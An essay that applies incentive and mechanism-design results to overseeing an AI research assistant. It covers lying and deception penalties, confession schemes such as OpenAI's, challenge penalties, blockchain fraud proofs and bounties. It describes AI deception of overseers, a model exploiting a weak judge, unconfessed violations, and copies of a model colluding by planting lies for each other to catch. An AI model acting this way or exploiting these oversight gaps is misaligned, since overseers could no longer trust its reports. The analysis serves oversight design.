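A true-or-false verdict can miss how much a claim misleads readers. If a treatment reduces deaths from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, "it halved the death rate" is true but gives most readers an exaggerated idea of the benefit. Rounding 1,012 patients to 1,000 misleads hardly anyone, even though the figure is literally inaccurate.

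Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, study penalties for lying and deception separately. In their model, a sender knows the facts and wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible, but the available words fit the facts imperfectly. On a résumé, for instance, grades may overstate or understate a candidate's ability. A lying cost rises with the distance between the message and what the language literally prescribes. A deception cost rises with the gap between the receiver's estimate and what the sender knows. The receiver understands the sender's incentives and corrects for the usual amount of exaggeration.

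The table gives four cases calculated with Bertomeu and Cheynel's formulas. In all four, the sender knows the facts exactly, and the language's errors vary as much as the facts do.

| Lying cost | Deception cost | Average exaggeration | Receiver's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.13 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 28% |

With only a lying cost, the candidate exaggerates their grades by a fixed amount. The employer can subtract that amount but still doesn't know whether the grades reflect the candidate's ability. A deception cost gives the candidate a reason to correct for misleading grades, even though the corrected report isn't literally true. The employer then learns more from the report and relies on it more heavily. This makes exaggeration more tempting, so the average exaggeration rises.

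Raising the lying cost makes messages more literal but less informative. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the most efficient way to reveal nearly everything is to combine a high deception cost with some tolerance for literal untruth. They also find that penalizing messages that are both untrue and misleading can sustain full disclosure at almost no cost to the sender.

In the model, receivers correct perfectly for predictable exaggeration, but many people who use an AI assistant will take an exaggerated claim at face value. A penalty on literal falsehood does more good for these people than for the receivers in the model.

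The model also takes the penalties as given, but someone has to decide whether a claim was misleading. The office could ask a reader the same question after they read the claim and again after they read the source, then compare the answers. Such verdicts would take longer and probably be less reliable. If t fell to 0.6 and e rose to 0.2, the required challenge rate would be 23.8%, and a true and fair claim would lose 0.43 points on average, more than three times the earlier loss. A sensible compromise is to reserve the full penalty for claims that are both false and misleading and use a lighter one for true claims that mislead.

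### A lower penalty for lies the AI admits

An overseer can also reduce the penalty for a lie that the AI reports itself. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show that someone who reports an offence should pay slightly less than the fine for a concealed offence multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance is 10%, the charge for confessing could be $99. Offenders then prefer to confess, but deterrence hardly changes because they still expect to pay almost as much for the offence. The authority also saves the cost of examining everyone who confesses.

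Suppose the research office challenges 20% of claims, with t = 0.8, e = 0.1 and F = 9. The assistant then loses an average of 0.6 points for a concealed lie and 0.18 for a true claim. If it forfeits the 1-point gain from a lie and loses a further 0.5 points when it confesses, it does better by confessing than by concealing the lie, and best by not lying.

A confession saves the office money mainly by revealing the lie in time. A concealed lie has an 84% chance of getting through and costs the office $240 when it does, so learning about it in time is worth about $200. A confession also spares the office a 20% chance of a $10 check, but this is worth only $2, and by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning even that saving disappears if handling a confession costs more than about $2.40.

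Mistaken verdicts make confession more valuable, since they force the authority to examine more people to achieve the same deterrence. Kaplow and Shavell also point out in a footnote that when verdicts can be mistaken and every guilty person confesses, everyone the authority punishes for a false denial is innocent. The research office would judge about 20 true claims a week to be false. It would have to keep penalising the assistant for them, which few overseers would find easy, because otherwise the assistant would have no reason to confess.

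Kaplow and Shavell also consider why some offenders stay silent. They may not know they have broken a rule, or they may know their offence is unusually hard to detect. If the assistant knows that a particular lie has only a 30% chance of exposure when challenged, it gains an average of 0.4 points by concealing the lie and loses 0.5 by confessing. A penalty for confessing that is based on the average chance of detection therefore attracts confessions mainly for lies that a check would probably have exposed, and the overseer would hear least about the lies it most needs help finding.

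### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a scheme in which a model is not penalized for confessing. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report listing the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

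In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong. It then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's method to an anonymous tip line, except that the model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for its bad behaviour. Kaplow and Shavell's offender, by contrast, has to pay to confess. The method therefore gives the model no new reason to behave well, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal misbehaviour without preventing it.

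OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, its reasoning model at the time, with tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, there was a 4.4% chance that the model would break an instruction and then not confess to it. Taken literally, this is the chance of both happening, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, but 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

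In another experiment, OpenAI trained a model's answers and confessions with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, which became less accurate as measured by a stronger judge. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that a truthful account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a convincing false one.

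The formula for the required challenge rate suggests an additional explanation. When the answer keeps its reward whatever the confession says, the model gains almost nothing from a false denial. Because this gain, g, is close to zero, even a weak judge and a small penalty are enough to deter the lie. By the same reasoning, the method would stop working if the overseer took away the answer's reward when the model confessed, because a false denial would then protect the whole reward.

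The research office could therefore use confessions to correct or withhold claims before anyone relies on them, and base penalties only on random challenges. The assistant would still have a reason to lie less, and it would lose nothing in training by admitting its lies.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model with relatively little computation and data. It is unclear whether the result will hold for more capable models, because a confession is also a claim. A report that nothing went wrong can be as hard to check as the answer, and a model that is good at predicting what the judge will notice might admit a minor fault to hide a serious one. The overseer should therefore fully check a random sample of answers whose confessions report no problem, and compare the results with the confessions.

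## Setting the penalty for a false accusation

Many schemes also penalize a challenger whose challenge fails. This false-accusation penalty, *a*, may be a fine, a lost bonus or a mark on a reviewer's record. It is meant to discourage careless and malicious challenges, but it also discourages well-founded ones, so the AI can lie more often before a challenge is worth making.

### The belief at which a challenge pays

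Suppose checks are perfect and an overseer assigns probability m to a particular claim being false. A challenge is worth making only if m exceeds (c + a)/(b + a). The deception rate p* has the same formula because an overseer who cannot tell claims apart must use the overall rate as m for every claim. The table shows the equilibrium for 1,000 claims a week with c = 1, b = 20, g = 1 and F = 9.

| Penalty a | Threshold, and deception rate | Challenges per week | True claims challenged | Lies that get through |
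|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100 | 95 | 45 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 100 | 90 | 86 |
| 4 | 20.8% | 100 | 79 | 188 |
| 10 | 36.7% | 100 | 63 | 330 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 4 quadruples the deception rate but does not change the number of challenges. Fewer true claims are challenged, but only because fewer claims are true. Each true claim still has a 10% chance of being challenged, so the penalty does not protect honest claims in this simple game.

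Real overseers find some claims more suspicious than others. If a citation looks 15% likely to be false, challenging it gains the overseer 2 on average when there is no penalty (0.15 × 20 − 1) and loses 1.4 when the penalty is 4. Training that rewards accepted claims will favour falsehoods that look too plausible to be worth challenging, and a larger penalty makes more falsehoods fit that description.

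### What the penalty buys

In that game, nobody gains by challenging a claim they know to be true, since the challenge costs c and never succeeds. A penalty is useful only where such a challenge can benefit the challenger.

Challenging a true claim can pay when verdicts are sometimes wrong. The research office's reviewer earns $240 for a catch and spends $10 on a check, and so had a reason to challenge every claim when the penalty for a false accusation was $10. The table shows how this incentive changes with the penalty when verdicts again expose 80% of lies and condemn 10% of true claims.

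| Penalty a | Average gain from challenging a certainly true claim | Belief above which a challenge pays |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $14 | Any |
| $10 | $5 | Any |
| $16 | −$0.40 | 0.2% |
| $30 | −$13 | 7% |
| $50 | −$31 | 15% |
| $100 | −$76 | 32% |

A penalty of about $16 is enough to stop the reviewer from challenging claims that are certainly true. Raising it further mainly lets more lies through. The best penalty rises with the rate of wrongful verdicts and with the payment for catching a lie, and it falls to zero if a groundless challenge would lose the reviewer money even without a penalty.

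A groundless challenge can also be profitable when someone else bears its cost. Suppose a reviewer can flag a claim in seconds, and a specialist then spends $10 checking it. With no penalty, the reviewer loses nothing by flagging every claim. With a $10 penalty, the reviewer flags a claim only when it is at least 4% likely to be false, which is roughly the probability at which a $240 catch justifies the cost of the check. As a rule of thumb, the penalty should equal the cost that a failed challenge imposes on other people. Schemes open to outsiders often collect the penalty in advance as a deposit.

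Neither reason applies to random checks that the overseer has committed to making. The reviewer doesn't choose which claims to check, so a penalty cannot improve the selection. It also gives the reviewer a motive to skip checks or find fault where there is none. If the office charges a penalty at all, it should do so only for challenges the reviewer chooses to make.

### A counter-offer that only a liar would accept

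The threshold matters because the overseer is unsure whether a claim is true. In other disputes, both sides know the truth but can't easily prove it to anyone else. A buyer and a seller may both know that a custom-made part is excellent, for example, when a court could not tell. Economists call such facts observable but not verifiable. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 how fines on both sides could bring out the truth in these cases, and Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole applied the idea to contracts in 1999.

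Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, describe a version in which the buyer makes the claim and the seller is the challenger:

1. The buyer announces what the good is worth. A contract fixes a price for every possible announcement, and a lower announcement means a lower price.
2. The seller accepts the announcement, and they trade at that price, or challenges it.
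3. After a challenge, the buyer immediately pays a fine and receives a counter-offer to buy the good for slightly more than the announced value.
4. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the counter-offer price and the buyer's fine.
5. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller pays a fine as well.

Suppose the good is worth 200 to the buyer, who announces 100. The counter-offer is 105. The buyer gains 95 by accepting, so a buyer who cares only about money will accept and reveal the lie. If the good really were worth 100, the buyer would lose 5 by accepting and would refuse.

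The prediction of perfect honesty comes from reasoning backwards from this last step. Because liars accept the counter-offer and honest buyers refuse it, the seller gains by challenging every lie and loses by challenging the truth. Knowing this, the buyer tells the truth as long as the fine plus the lowest counter-offer exceeds the honest price. Nobody ever pays a fine, so in theory the fines can be as large as the designer likes. In the inspection game, complete honesty would remove the overseer's reason to check, but here a challenge costs nothing unless it fails, and a seller who knows the truth knows which challenges will succeed.

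### What people did with it

Fehr and colleagues tested the mechanism at the University of Melbourne. In each round a seller chose between low effort, which cost 30 and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer, and high effort, which cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. The buyer could announce any value from 100 to 300 in steps of 20. The counter-offer was the announced value plus 5, and each fine was 250. In theory, the mechanism would lead sellers to choose high effort and buyers to tell the truth, and each side would earn 70. Without it, buyers would announce 100 whatever the quality, sellers would choose low effort, and together they would earn 90.

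Participants played ten rounds with changing partners, then ten more in which either side could opt out of the mechanism. Three further versions were meant to fix the mechanism's faults. The first lowered the price for every announcement by 20, so that an honest buyer earned more. The second kept those lower prices and cut the fine to 80. The third kept the original rules, but participants received an explanation of the other side's incentives and practised against a computer that played as the theory predicts.

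The final article is Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*. The table uses counts from the article's online appendix and the 2014 version, combining rounds with high and low effort. A lie is small if it understates the value by at most 60.

| Version | Buyers telling the truth | Small lies | Small lies challenged | Counter-offers refused after a small lie | Pairs opting out |
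|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fine of 250 | 34% | 57% | 24% | 88% | 65% |
| Lower prices | 49% | 16% | 59% | 79% | 66% |
| Lower prices, fine of 80 | 35% | 14% | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Intensive training, fine of 250 | 64% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 65% |

In the original version, most buyers told small lies and sellers let most of them pass. Buyers refused the counter-offer after 81% of the challenges to a lie, small or large. Each refusal cost both sides 250, and the average pair earned 7, far below the 90 that theory predicts without any mechanism. Experience did not help, because sellers challenged small lies less often as the rounds went on.

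The sellers' caution made sense. If a buyer with a good worth 260 announces 240, a seller who doesn't challenge receives 175, while one who challenges receives 495 if the buyer accepts the counter-offer and loses 250 if the buyer refuses. The seller should therefore challenge only if acceptance is at least 57% likely. In the original version, buyers refused all 14 counter-offers that followed this lie. Sellers knew that the claim was false, but challenging it still depended on a belief threshold, now about how the accused buyer would react.

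Fehr and colleagues explain the refusals mainly as retaliation. Refusing the counter-offer of 245 costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745, so a buyer will refuse if they are willing to give up just over two cents to make the seller lose a dollar. A seller would challenge a buyer who was certain to refuse only if they were willing to give up $1.27 for each dollar the buyer lost. A survey two weeks before the experiment supports this account. Buyers who scored above the median for repaying harm with harm were 22 percentage points more likely to tell a small lie.

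Confusion probably played a larger part than Fehr and colleagues suggest. They write that the intensive training did not reduce retaliation, but when effort was high, the share of counter-offers refused after a small lie fell from 95% (35 of 37) to 55% (23 of 42). Retaliation probably accounts for many of the remaining refusals, and it was still enough to keep average earnings at 54.5 per pair.

### Smaller fines and the fear of false accusation

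The low fine made sellers much more willing to challenge lies, and they challenged nearly every small one. Yet only 34.5% of buyers told the truth. After high effort, 41% of them announced 100, the lowest value allowed, for a good worth 260. Almost all expected a challenge, and when it came they nearly always accepted the counter-offer.

The huge lie was safer than honesty. A buyer who announced 100 and accepted the counter-offer of 105 was sure of 75 after paying the fine of 80. An honest buyer earned 90 if the seller accepted the announcement but lost 80 if the seller challenged it. The huge lie was therefore the better choice for anyone who thought an honest announcement had more than a 9% chance of being challenged. Sellers in fact challenged 3 of the 46 honest announcements after high effort, or 6.5%, so the fear was only slightly exaggerated. Buyers who were more averse to risk were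 also more likely to choose the huge lie. Those who had turned down an even bet to win $12 or lose $10 told 64 huge lies and made 34 honest announcements. Those who had taken the bet told one huge lie and made 12 honest announcements.

Fear had a different effect when prices were lower but the fine was still 250. After high effort, 38% of buyers announced more than the good was worth, paying extra to avoid an accusation. Sellers challenged only one of 90 honest announcements, but just 39% of buyers believed that sellers would never challenge one. When Fehr and colleagues made it impossible to challenge a true announcement, these overpayments disappeared after high effort. This result helps identify the cause of the overpayments, but a real scheme cannot block false challenges without already knowing the truth.

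Both results matter for choosing a. If the penalty is too small to stop groundless challenges, it harms more than just the people who are challenged, because other honest claimants change what they say to avoid the risk. In most of these experiments, though, the fear of being challenged far exceeded the risk, and a heavier penalty on challengers might have done little to reduce it.

### Making the challenger pay first

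The 2021 article includes a new mechanism that works much better. The buyer and seller announce the value at the same time. If they agree, they trade at the corresponding price. If they disagree, the seller immediately pays a fine and then decides whether to challenge. The buyer's fine and the counter-offer work as before, but the seller pays no further fine if the buyer refuses the counter-offer.

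The seller can no longer avoid the fine by backing down. With the prices and fines of the original version, the seller would need to be only 35% sure that the buyer would accept, instead of 57%. A seller who has just paid a fine because the buyer lied may also press the challenge to retaliate.

In the first ten rounds, sellers pressed 50 of the 53 disputes in which the buyer had understated the value, and buyers accepted the counter-offer in 37 of those. About three quarters of buyers told the truth when the seller had chosen high effort. In the second phase, sellers chose high effort in 366 of 400 cases, and well over 90% of buyers then told the truth.

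The drawback was a burst of early false accusations. In the same first ten rounds, sellers also pressed 69 of the 131 disputes in which the buyer had not understated the value, and 63 of those ended in refusal. A fine that the challenger has already paid can't deter the final step, whether the challenge is right or wrong. Fehr and colleagues also prove that in some circumstances the new mechanism lets both sides settle on the same false announcement where the old one would have produced the truth. The equivalent in AI oversight would be a reviewer who approves whatever the AI says because disagreeing is burdensome.

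### When the two sides are slightly unsure

In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) chose payoffs that made retaliation expensive. A good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who paid 35 after announcing "high" or 10 after announcing "low". Each fine was 25, and so was the counter-offer price after "low". A buyer who had lied about a good worth 70 would give up 45 by refusing the counter-offer.

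Challenges then worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of true announcements, and buyers accepted more than 90% of the counter-offers that followed a lie. But buyers with a high-quality good still lied more than 30% of the time. They would have earned more by telling the truth unless a true announcement had more than about a 25% chance of being challenged, but most buyers expected to earn more by lying. Most of the buyers who told the truth expected this too, so much of the honesty in the experiment came from the buyers' own scruples.

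When each side's information about the good was right only 90% or 95% of the time, lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall with experience. Information that was right 99% of the time did as much harm as information that was right 95% of the time.

The reason is that the buyer learns from a challenge. Suppose the two qualities are equally likely, each side's information is right 95% of the time, and everyone reports honestly. A buyer whose information points to low quality says "low", and the seller challenges. If only sellers whose information points to high quality would challenge, the buyer should now think the two values equally likely, for an average of 45, and accept the offer at 25. But then a seller who also thinks the good is poor can gain by challenging, because acceptance brings 50 instead of 10. A buyer who honestly says "low" therefore risks a false challenge.

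Aghion and colleagues barred sellers from challenging the announcement "high", which buyers had nothing to gain by making falsely. Lying fell dramatically when information was perfect but remained common when it was uncertain. An overseer can apply the same idea by exempting from challenge any statement that the AI has nothing to gain by making falsely.

A later design seems to handle uncertainty better. In *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) developed a two-stage mechanism in which both sides report at the same time, and proved that it tolerates small amounts of uncertainty about the facts. In their experiments, it produced high rates of truth-telling with and without such uncertainty and did better than several earlier mechanisms. People also chose to use it when given the option, unlike most pairs in the experiments of Fehr and colleagues. The earlier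 failures therefore seem to come from particular designs, and two-sided fines may still be workable.

### When the accused is an AI

These mechanisms need a challenger who knows, or almost knows, the truth. AI overseers usually don't, which is why checking takes so much effort. The closest fit is an expert reviewer who can see that a summary is slanted but could not easily prove it to a third party.

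The counter-offer is also hard to copy in AI training. It works because the good is worth more to a buyer who has lied than to one who has told the truth, whatever the court knows. A model in training receives only the rewards that its overseer assigns, and those cannot depend on a fact that nobody checks. Claims about the AI's own needs are an exception. Suppose an assistant is rewarded only for finishing a job, and it says the job needs 100 hours of computing when it needs 60. An overseer could challenge the claim and offer 95 hours. An assistant that had exaggerated would accept, and one that had told the truth would refuse because it could not finish the job in 95 hours.

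For other claims, the threat of a check can replace the counter-offer. After a challenge, the research assistant could either withdraw its claim and lose 6 points or stand by it and face a verdict. With the error rates above and a lie penalty of 9, standing by a lie loses 7 points on average and standing by a true claim loses 0.9, so the assistant would withdraw a lie but stand by a true claim. Deterring lies would require challenging about 16% of claims, slightly more than the 14% needed without the option to withdraw, but challenges would reveal every ordinary lie instead of 80% of them. An assistant that knew its lie was unusually hard to expose would still do better to stand by it.

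Retaliation may matter much less with AI models than with people. A model trained only on its own reward gains nothing by giving up 15 points to make the overseer lose 745, and training should slowly remove the habit if it appears. This is a prediction from how such training works, since the experiments described here involved only people. A designer should still make refusal clearly worse for a liar than acceptance. Noise in training can easily hide a gap of 15 points beside a fine of 250, so the gap of 45 in the experiment by Aghion and colleagues is a better example to follow.

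Exaggerated fear of accusation may also fade in training, because training responds to the challenges a model actually receives, whereas buyers acted on what they imagined sellers would do. If reviewers falsely challenge one true claim in 90, training gives the model little incentive to change what it says. But the model will learn to leave out true claims if reviewers are careless.

Two theoretical results are encouraging about accused parties of this kind. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) presents a mechanism that works even if the players never reason backwards and only adjust their behaviour toward whatever they regret not having done. That is closer to how training changes a model than the foresight Moore and Repullo assume. The mechanism's main restriction is that it covers a narrower class of rules than theirs. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences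 for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) shows that much simpler mechanisms are enough if the players have even a tiny preference for telling the truth and the available punishments meet one condition. Training might give a model such a preference, but later training that rewards something else could easily remove such a small one.

A reviewer who risks a fine will hesitate, much as the sellers did, and people often feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Suppose a reviewer counts losses double. With c = 1, b = 20 and a = 4, the probability of a false claim at which the reviewer will challenge it rises from 20.8% to 34.5%, and an AI that has adapted to this reviewer can lie that much more. With no penalty, counting losses double raises the threshold only from 5% to 9.5%.

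An organisation can allow for this by setting a smaller fine. In the research office, a reviewer who weighs gains and losses equally, and who is paid $240 for each catch and fined $30 for each false accusation, will challenge any claim at least 7% likely to be false. A reviewer who counts losses double would challenge only claims at least 23% likely to be false, but cutting the fine to $10 would lower that threshold to 7%. The office has to know how its reviewers weigh losses, because a $10 fine gives one who weighs gains and losses equally a reason to challenge every claim.

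Dropping the fine and paying less for a catch would not solve the problem. A $67.50 payment with no fine gives the same thresholds as a $240 payment with a $30 fine (7% for the first reviewer and 23% for the second), because the net gain and net loss shrink in the same proportion. The smaller payment also gives reviewers less reason to look closely at a doubtful claim.

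## Rewarding outside challengers with bounties and deposits

An organisation can also have outsiders challenge claims and pay only those who succeed. The claimant puts up a deposit with each claim, and anyone who shows that the claim is false receives some or all of it. The deposit therefore both penalises lying and rewards catching a lie. Software companies have long paid similar bounties for reports of security flaws, but the most thoroughly analysed schemes come from blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly.

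### How a fraud proof works

Running a computation on a blockchain is expensive because every computer has to repeat it. An *optimistic rollup* moves the work elsewhere and relies on challenges to keep it honest:

1. An operator puts up a deposit, processes a batch of transactions on its own machine and posts the result on the blockchain.
2. For a fixed period, usually seven days, anyone willing to risk a deposit can dispute the result.
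3. The challenger submits a *fraud proof*, which is evidence of an error that a program on the blockchain can check for itself. Often the two sides first narrow their dispute to a single step by halving.
4. The loser forfeits its deposit, and the winner receives some or all of it. If nobody challenges in time, the result stands.

The research office could copy this by asking the assistant's developer to deposit $200 on each claim. An AI model has no money to lose, so the deposit makes it more honest only if the developer penalizes the model in training for each forfeited deposit.

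### The verifier's dilemma

These schemes work only if someone checks. If nobody cheats, checking costs money and earns nothing, so nobody checks, and cheating then becomes profitable. Blockchain researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*.

Conway and colleagues describe it as a game between a submitter, who can do the computation honestly or make up a result, and a validator, who can check the result or accept it. The dollar amounts here are invented.

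| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of running the computation, for either side | $10 |
| R | Validator's reward for a successful challenge | $200 |
| L | Validator's loss if a false result goes unchallenged | $50 |
| S | Submitter's deposit, lost after a successful challenge | $200 |
| B | Submitter's gain if a false result goes unchallenged | $40 |

As in the inspection game, the submitter cheats at the rate that leaves the validator indifferent between checking and accepting, which is C/(R + L), or 4% here. Cheating saves the submitter the cost C of running the computation, so the validator has to check with probability (B + C)/(B + S), or 21%, to remove the gain from cheating. A validator who cares only about money won't check a submitter who cheats in 3% of cases, because each check would lose the validator $2.50 on average.

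Outsiders who don't use the result lose nothing when it is false, so L is zero for them and the cheating rate rises to 5%. Only the reward gives them a reason to check, so the size of the deposit matters more for them than for an employee of the research office.

Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, adds the option of challenging a result without checking it first. A validator who challenges a correct result loses a deposit, while one who challenges a false result gains half of the operator's deposit. If the deposits are equal, challenging without checking is profitable on average only when the result is more than two-thirds likely to be false. Landis shows that always being honest is stable if checking is free, but not if checking has any cost.

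Rollups have mostly avoided the problem so far for reasons outside the model. Landis notes that frequent users have their own incentives to run a checking program, and that in 2023 the leading rollups still restricted who could act as operator. A program that checks results at random would also solve the dilemma, but this becomes expensive when the operator could gain a lot by cheating. If a successful theft would bring 24 times the operator's deposit, the program would have to check more than 96% of results.

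Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, prove a more general result. They consider a trainer paid to produce a machine-learning model and a verifier who reruns a few randomly chosen stages of the training. If the verifier can report only "success" or "fail", checking has a cost, and honest work always passes an honest check, then no system of payments can make it stable for both sides to always act honestly. When the trainer is honest, an honest verifier always reports "success", so a lazy verifier can send the same report, receive the same payment and save the cost of checking.

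The theorem doesn't rule out a verifier who reports more than success or failure. Zhao and colleagues propose that the trainer secretly pick some stages as flags and run each with one of two alternative sets of random numbers, which changes the stage's exact result without harming the model. The verifier earns a reward for identifying each flag and its type. This normally requires rerunning the stage, because a guess between the two types is wrong half the time and a wrong guess brings a penalty. If a rerun costs $1 and a fifth of stages are flags, an honest verifier spends about $1.20 per stage, because flagged stages need a second run. A reward of more than $6 per flag covers the verifier's costs even if no trainer ever cheats.

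To settle disagreements, the scheme assigns several verifiers to each task and assumes that most are honest. Like halving, it needs reruns to give identical results, so it does not suit judgements about a summary. For citations, the research office could have the assistant record the first word of each cited page in sealed form and pay reviewers only if they report the same word. That would show that a reviewer had opened the source, but not that they had considered whether it supports the claim.

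### What a challenger's deposit does to deterrence

*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes deposits for work whose quality is uncertain, such as contributions to open-source software. A judge settles each dispute and also puts up a deposit, because anyone can challenge the ruling before a new judge. The central condition is that the claimant's deposit must exceed the cost of a challenge divided by the probability that the claim is wrong. If a challenge costs $10 and 5% of claims are wrong, the deposit must exceed $200.

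Shi and Joo note that if challengers must also put up a deposit, the claimant's deposit has to be larger, because challengers have to allow for the times they lose. The table gives the claimant's minimum deposit when a challenge costs $10.

| Challenger's deposit | If 5% of claims are wrong | If 20% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200 | $50 |
| $10 | $390 | $90 |
| $20 | $580 | $130 |
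| $50 | $1,150 | $250 |

This is the belief threshold for challenges seen from the claimant's side. It causes a problem if the rules set the challenger's deposit as a fraction of the claimant's, an option Shi and Joo suggest. When 5% of claims are wrong, any fraction above about 5.3% makes an average challenge unprofitable, however large the deposits are. Equal deposits would discourage any challenger who was less than 50% sure the claim was wrong, even though they look fair.

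Shi and Joo conclude that truth is the only rational outcome when their condition holds. This conclusion is too strong, because the condition depends on the error rate, which would fall to zero if every claimant became honest. They partly recognise this and suggest that schemes pay some challengers to investigate regardless of expected profit, especially where people believe errors are rare.

### Why more challengers can mean less checking

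When anyone can challenge a claim, each potential challenger may wait for another to do the work, so opening challenges to everyone may not make a check more likely. Suppose a claim is 5% likely to be false, and each of its users would gain $800 if anyone exposed it as false. Each user then expects to gain $40 from a check, whoever makes it. If a check costs $10, the ratio of cost to expected gain, x, is 0.25.

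A user's own check matters only if none of the other n − 1 users checks. At the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each user is indifferent between checking and waiting, so the chance that none of the others checks must equal x. The chance that a given user doesn't check is therefore x^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody checks is x^(n/(n−1)).

| Potential challengers | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
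|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

A single user would always check, since $40 is more than $10. As the number of users grows, the chance that nobody checks approaches 25%. Users also sometimes waste effort because two or three of them check the same claim.

This calculation holds the deception rate fixed, but a strategic claimant would adjust it to the amount of checking. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) models a claimant and validators who respond to each other's behavior, with successful challengers sharing the reward. In its example, a check costs $1, the claimant's deposit is $1 million, each validator risks $100,000, and a successful false claim could steal $1 billion. With one validator, the claimant lies about 0.9 times per million claims and the validator checks 99.9% of them. With twelve validators, each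 checks 44% of claims and the claimant lies 5.3 times per million.

The chance that nobody checks a given claim stays at 0.1%, because that is the rate at which lying breaks even. With more validators, each expects a smaller share of the reward, so false claims must be more common for checking to be worthwhile. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore recommend using as few validators as possible, with some spares in case of technical failures. If two of the twelve go offline unexpectedly, the chance that nobody checks rises to about 0.3%. If there were only one validator and it failed, there would be no protection.

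The analysis also covers outsiders who can challenge without putting up a deposit. With one such outsider and one validator who has a deposit at stake, the outsider never checks at equilibrium. The validator has more to lose, and the lying rate that just makes checking worthwhile for the validator is too low to make it worthwhile for the outsider. Opening challenges to outsiders may therefore add little. The research office could avoid most of the waste by picking one outsider at random for each claim and making that person responsible for checking it.

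### Cheats who challenge themselves

A reward paid from a cheat's deposit can go back to the cheat. If the operator of a rollup posts a false result and an honest validator challenges it, the operator can also challenge it from a second account and arrange for that account to win first. Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, calculates that if the winner receives a share α of the deposit, the cheat loses only the remaining 1 − α. Most rollups pay the winner nearly all of the deposit, so the cheat loses almost nothing. The false result is still rejected, but the cheat can afford to keep posting false results until nobody checks one.

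A cheat without a second account can auction the right to win the dispute. Validators who have each prepared a valid challenge will bid almost the whole reward, because they earn nothing if they lose the race. If they value winning at between $180 and $200, the price in a second-price auction averages $190 with three bidders and $196 with nine. The cheat collects that money, so more competition among challengers makes cheating cheaper, though the cost of taking part limits how many will bid.

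Mamageishvili and Felten describe a common defence, destroying part of the deposit instead of paying it all out. If the scheme destroys half of a $200 deposit, a cheat who wins the dispute from a second account still loses $100. But honest challengers then earn only $100 for a catch, and among outsiders with nothing else at stake the equilibrium cheating rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Returning it to 5% would take a $400 deposit. Lee also proposes delaying the reward and having challengers commit to sealed challenges before revealing them.

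Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask when a scheme can both keep honest challengers from losing money on average, even in the worst case, and make a cheat with accomplices lose at least a set share of the deposit. If only one challenger can win and the cheat sells priority, the accomplices can always outbid honest challengers, because their money returns to the cheat. If an independent party sells priority, bidding uses up the profit meant to pay for checking. A single reward can work when the scheme picks the winner at random, but the reward has to grow with the number of challengers.

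If all valid challengers share the reward equally, they don't have to compete to be first. Suppose there are 20 challengers, eight of them accomplices of the cheat. Finding an error costs each challenger $10 and pursuing the dispute costs $5, and the cheat's side must lose at least 70% of the deposit. The deposit then has to be at least $400, of which the challengers share $300. A single reward with a fair random draw would need a deposit of only about $273, because just one challenger would pay to pursue the dispute. Shared rewards therefore require a higher deposit, but they don't depend on a fair queue.

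Lee and colleagues emphasise that the deposit for shared rewards need not grow as more honest challengers join, but this is true only within limits. With eight accomplices, a $400 deposit is enough for up to 26 challengers. Beyond that, even paying out the whole deposit would not cover everyone's costs, so each extra challenger adds $15 to the deposit required.

Self-challenge requires the claimant to know which claims are false. A developer who knowingly publishes false claims could always be the first to challenge them, so rewarding only the first challenger is a poor choice there. If the model lies without the developer's knowledge, the danger is in using copies of the same model as challengers. If training added together the rewards from both roles, subtracting 9 points for a caught lie and giving 10 for catching one, the model would gain a point each time one copy planted a lie for another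 to find.

### When a bounty makes lies worth allowing

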